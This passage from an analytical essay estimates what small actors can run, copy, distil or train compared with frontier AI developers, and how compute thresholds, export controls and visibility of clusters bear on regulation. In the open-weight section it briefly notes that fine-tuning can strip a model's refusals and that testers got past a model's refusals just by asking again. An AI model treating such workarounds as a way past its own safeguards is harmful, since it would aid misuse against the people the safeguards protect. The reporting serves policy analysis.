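| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone |

The scale of such projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, much faster than that of frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends held, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubts that they will, because volunteers would have to find an enormous number of chips. Folding@home and Bitcoin are precedents for gathering that much hardware. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, it could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days,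 as much as GPT-4's training. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The Folding@home comparison is generous, since it assumes that home computers with little memory would lose nothing to communication. Going from one machine to eight also wastes about a third of the useful computation, and a naive extrapolation puts the loss at five-sixths for 10,000 machines. Still, calling a volunteer-built frontier model impossible would be premature, and Epoch AI considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle than finding the chips.

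### Who trains frontier models

Five companies stand out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates their computing power in units of one Nvidia H100. The H100 is a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, as many as ten of the desktops in the example combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
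| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025. Only part of OpenAI's computing goes into training. In 2025 it used about half to serve customers, and much of the rest goes to experiments.

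A single run is cheaper, but still costs far more than a small actor could afford. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of the cost of the most expensive run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. These figures include hardware costs only in proportion to how much of the hardware's life the run uses up, so a company that had to buy the chips would need much more money up front.

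OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five companies together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rich newcomer could rent chips too, so the barrier is mostly money.

### Why large training runs are visible

A training run the size of Grok 4's, finished in 100 days at 30% of peak speed, would take about 190,000 H100s. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, they would draw around 200 megawatts. Nobody could hide that many chips in a garage, because the building needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment, and the chips come from a handful of suppliers who know their customers. Epoch AI made its estimates from company disclosures, financial filings and its own study of data centres, though it had no power to inspect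 the data centres.

It is harder to see how the chips are used, since the same ones can train a model or answer customers' questions. Epoch's interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between these uses. To learn about a particular training run, a regulator needs reports from the developer or the cloud provider, or some way to check the chips.

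Several governments have passed laws that regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements are for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The desktop in the example would take 3,200 years to reach the European threshold.

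President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second whose machines shared one data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguished clusters from collections of separate computers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Chip export controls rely on the same physical facts. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but had slower links. A year later the government dropped the link speed test and restricted such chips by their computing performance. It has since loosened the policy, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The controls target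 a rival state rather than small actors, but they depend on the narrow supply chain that Branwen described.

All these thresholds weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years a run of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP could do what takes 10^25 today, and strangers working together over the internet have already completed a run that large. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, but only if it knows about them. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit the ability of rules that depend on large data centres to cover smaller training runs.

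Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much stricter limits. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A hidden cluster just under that size, running at 30% of peak speed, would take six to seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A single participant in Covenant-72B would have exceeded the cluster limit, because eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the limits would otherwise have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

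A plan this strict has drawbacks that the current laws avoid. A university department or a small company can afford sixteen H100s, so inspectors would have to deal with many harmless owners. The plan also requires the major powers, above all the United States and China, to agree and to trust each other's inspections.

### Yudkowsky's call for limits on clusters

In 2006 Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on legal limits to stop AI, but he has since become one of their best-known advocates. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, and to track every GPU sold. He wanted an international ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, with no exceptions for militaries, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

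Part of the explanation is that by 2023 frontier training needed the large, visible installations that he had thought AI could do without. He had also lost confidence in his preferred alternative, a single team that would build a friendly AI first, and he now expected that anyone who built superhuman AI under present conditions would kill everyone. Because the other options looked hopeless, a difficult political campaign looked better to him.

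Yudkowsky hadn't given up the argument about laptops. His ceiling was to move down over the years to make up for better algorithms, which implies that any fixed limit would eventually fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested that the safest starting limit was around eight of the best GPUs of 2024. Nobody could keep more than that without international monitoring, even in a garage.

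## What small actors can run, copy and build

A small actor with eight data-centre chips can run a very good model that somebody else has trained, but has far too few chips to train a frontier model. Running a model requires a machine with enough memory. Copying one requires its developer to publish it or at least let people see its answers. Building one requires the full training compute, or better methods that reduce it.

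### Running a model on a desktop

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One example is Kimi K2.6, a model with one trillion parameters that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. It tied for first place among open-weight models with a score of 54 in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-5.5, the best closed model, scored 60.

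At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The RTX 5090, a top Nvidia gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 16 of them just to hold the model. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, would need 44 cards.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the parameters. For every token it produces, the chip has to fetch from memory each parameter it uses. Kimi K2.6 doesn't use all of them every time. As ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* explains, most of its layers contain 384 "experts", or groups of parameters, and only a few of these work on any one token. That makes 32 billion active parameters, or 16 gigabytes. The most a machine can manage, if it produces one token at a time, is then

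tokens per second = bytes the memory can deliver per second / bytes needed per token

The RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1.8 terabytes a second, according to ToolHalla's *Best Local LLMs for RTX 5090 in 2026*. That would allow about 110 tokens a second if the whole model fitted on the card, but it doesn't, so most of the parameters have to be read from slower memory or storage. Ordinary desktop memory, at 100 gigabytes a second, would limit the speed to about 6 tokens a second, but few desktops have room for 500 gigabytes of it. With a solid-state drive at 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take more than a second and a half.

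At two FLOP per active parameter per token, generating 110 tokens a second takes 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what a good graphics card can do, so computing speed is not an obstacle.

Most people with one card therefore run smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, but at 4 bits each they take only 13.5 gigabytes. The formula gives a limit of about 133 tokens a second, and Nvidia reports 131 on an RTX 5090. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports 236 for a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, about twice what the formula allows. The software exceeds the limit by predicting several tokens ahead, which the full model then checks in one pass through its parameters. Serving several users from the same pass raised the total to 1,452 tokens a second. Both reports come from organisations promoting the products,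 so typical speeds may be lower.

These models are surprisingly capable. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion, according to Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By November another small model, Nanbeige4.3-33B, led Qwen 3.8 27B by 306 points to 303 on a different index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

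A small model can match a larger one's overall score and still do worse on factual knowledge. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that an earlier version, Qwen3.5 27B, matched GPT-5 on its medium setting overall. It beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on tasks that involve using tools over many steps, but scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers. Artificial Analysis attributes this gap to size, because a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts and can't make up for it by reasoning longer. Giving the model a search engine would presumably help.

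In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, an Alibaba model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The gap seems not to have closed by April 2026, when GPT-5 was eight months old and the desktop models had caught up only with its lower settings.

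Somebody with more money can run larger models without a data centre. Nvidia sells desk-side machines with enough memory for models of around 100 to 300 billion parameters. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K2.6. A small actor can also rent such a server by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model and spreads the cost over many customers.

### Copying through published weights

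Downloading Kimi K2.6 over a connection of 100 million bits a second takes about 11 hours. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. A desktop running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need 1,800 years for the same computation. As with Kurzweil's speech recogniser, the training only has to be done once, and the result can then be copied. Anyone who downloads the model also benefits from the developer's data and failed experiments, without learning much about either.

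How much small actors gain from this depends on how good the published models are. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the open-weight models were four months behind on average. Other measures in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, show longer lags.

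The best evidence on hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and let them try each one five times. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

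| What the tests cover | Published | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 during 2025 | AISI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

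Four months may understate how far open-weight models lag. Edwards and Emberson also give the average gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Those scores put it between five and eight months behind, but the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, so a lag of four months is also possible.

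The lag is also measured from the day a closed model is publicly released. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers, which makes the true gap longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, suggests that the usual indexes may not represent the frontier very well. It predicts that open-weight models will stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer works, while closed models keep moving on to harder and more valuable tasks.

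That seems to have happened with hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI cautioned that its July result couldn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reports that when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

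A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, which a small actor can afford. Rented computing can cost even less. AISI estimated the cost of one long attack on its simulated network at $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

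The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this once people have the weights. Those people can also train the model further, which is often enough to stop it refusing harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this just by asking again.

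### Copying through a model's answers

A developer without access to a model's weights can still use distillation to copy part of what the model has learned. The developer sends the model a large number of questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions, many of which it could never have found by trial and error.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this saves. The Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models that Alibaba had already built. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9%. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data. Training the smallest model on that much data would take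 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a desktop running at a third of its peak speed could finish in about two weeks. The 32-billion-parameter model would take around nine months. It would also need about 500 gigabytes of memory with the usual training methods, or less if builders trained only a small set of added parameters.

Small actors can therefore use distillation. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere made s1-32B by training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. According to Epoch's data, s1-32B scored 59.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the original Alibaba model scored 47%. But Alibaba and Google did nearly all of the computation behind s1-32B.

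Larger companies use the technique as well. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens that way. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. These companies have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Very small student models can't store all of the teacher model's knowledge, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. To get the best reasoning, developers also need to train a model on its own attempts at problems. The leading companies could also prevent distillation of their strongest models by not releasing them to the public.

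### The companies that publish

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not small actors by the definition used here, even if OpenAI is much larger. Without companies like these, people with desktops would have little worth running, and such companies change their minds about releasing weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for open models. In April 2026 Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, without the weights, but in August it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

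Developers of open-weight models publish them partly for commercial reasons, and a company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. If open-weight models become that valuable, their developers may prefer to sell access instead of publishing the weights. They couldn't recall the models already published, but the best freely available model would stop improving while frontier models continued to improve.

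### Building a model from scratch

A small actor who doesn't want to depend on anyone's published model has to train one. This gets cheaper as chips improve, and also because of algorithmic efficiency: researchers keep finding designs, training methods and data that reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, a training run of *F* operations comes within a budget of *B* operations after

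ln(*F*/*B*) / ln(*a*) years

People have rebuilt GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, several times. OpenAI trained it in 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, puts the cost of the original training run at about $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model for $672, in 24 hours on a server with eight H100s. In January 2026 he matched its performance for about $73, in three hours on the same kind of server.

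The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, partly because chips became cheaper. If price-performance improved by between a third and a half each year, as the trends for graphics cards and data-centre chips suggest, better methods account for a factor of only 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Karpathy's own two runs used the same hardware, and the training time fell eightfold in eighteen months, or fourfold a year. That rate is probably too high, since he had kept the 2024 version close to OpenAI's design and left out improvements that other people were already using. The costs also cover only the final run, not the experiments that showed how to do it so cheaply.

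Broader estimates disagree even more. The figure of about 3 times a year, which Scott Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast, comes from an Epoch AI study of how well language models predict text. The study found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, but the data were consistent with halving times from five to fourteen months, which correspond to improvements of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses test results, placing models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty to compare models that took different tests. It estimates about 6 times a year, with a wide margin of error.

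Estimates of how fast later developers catch up with an earlier model are higher still, at 16 to 60 times a year. They measure how quickly the least computation that any model has used to reach a given score falls. Part of the difference is real, because a developer who is catching up knows the goal is reachable, can read about how others got there, and can train on the earlier model's answers. But this means the estimates partly measure copying. They also count any tuning to benchmarks as progress, and rely on some unverified estimates of older models' scores.

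Comparing just two models can give a misleading picture of how fast training methods are improving. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 86 times less training compute. Epoch suspects that Grok 4's training used compute inefficiently. That is a likelier explanation than methods improving so fast that the compute requirement would fall several-thousandfold in a year. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5, which scored a little higher, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

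These rates lead to very different dates. Suppose a small actor has $10,000, pays about $3 an hour for each H100, as Karpathy did, and runs them at 30% of peak speed. That buys about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. For each of two existing models, the table shows how long after its release this would be enough to match it, assuming computing gets no cheaper.

| Improvement in methods per year | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP, March 2023) | Kimi K2.5 (6 × 10^24 FLOP, January 2026) |
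|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Late 2030 | 2032 |
| 6 times | Late 2027 | Early 2030 |
| 16 times | Spring 2026 | 2028 |
| 60 times | Spring 2025 | Late 2027 |

Adding a 49% annual improvement in price-performance would shorten the waits in the top row by about a quarter and the other waits by less.

At the two highest rates, $10,000 should already be enough to train a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch, but there is little sign of this. The strangers who trained Covenant-72B over the internet used more than a hundred times as much computation as $10,000 buys, and their model still fell short of GPT-4. They worked under unusual handicaps, so this isn't a fair test of the best methods, but it suggests that the highest rates are only available to people who have access to somebody else's stronger model, or to a skilled team that can run many experiments.

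The largest training runs of late 2026 probably use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly a million times what $10,000 buys. If the cost of matching such a run fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would take more than twelve years to come within that budget, and at a factor of 60 it would take more than three. Frontier training compute is growing much faster than chips are getting cheaper, so a builder with a fixed budget falls further behind unless new methods help small runs more than large ones.

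Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that new methods are more likely to favour well-funded developers. Testing an idea takes computing power, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer, save more computing power on large training runs than on small ones. Large companies can also copy whatever small teams publish. A shortage of computing power pushes people to be inventive, and small teams sometimes catch up quickly. A group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch doubts that ingenuity can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and a person with $10,000 has a far larger disadvantage.

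### What the early writers expected

Yudkowsky and Berglas worried that a small group would build AGI itself. No small group has built a frontier model yet, and by most of these estimates, even a 2023 frontier model will cost more than $10,000 to build for at least another year.

Moravec came closest to predicting what happened. He expected robots to get skills that had been trained at the factory, much as a desktop computer gets a trained model like Qwen3.8 27B. But he expected manufacturers to sell the copies, and did not predict that companies would give them away.

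Yudkowsky's concern about understanding has partly come true through downloadable models. Building a mind from poorly understood parts still takes considerable skill, but someone with almost none can download a model, and may have no idea how it works or how to make it safe. Unlike in his scenario, the original developer first had to build the model and choose to release it. A government that wants to prevent a release has one company to deal with, but to reverse one it would have to find everyone who kept a copy.

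Open-weight models aren't AGI by most accounts, so what people have copied so far is less dangerous than what he had in mind. If a company published an AGI's weights, who could run it would depend on its size. An AGI the size of Kimi K3 would need about two servers, each with eight data-centre chips and costing several hundred thousand dollars. A start-up could afford to buy them, and a hobbyist could rent them for an afternoon.
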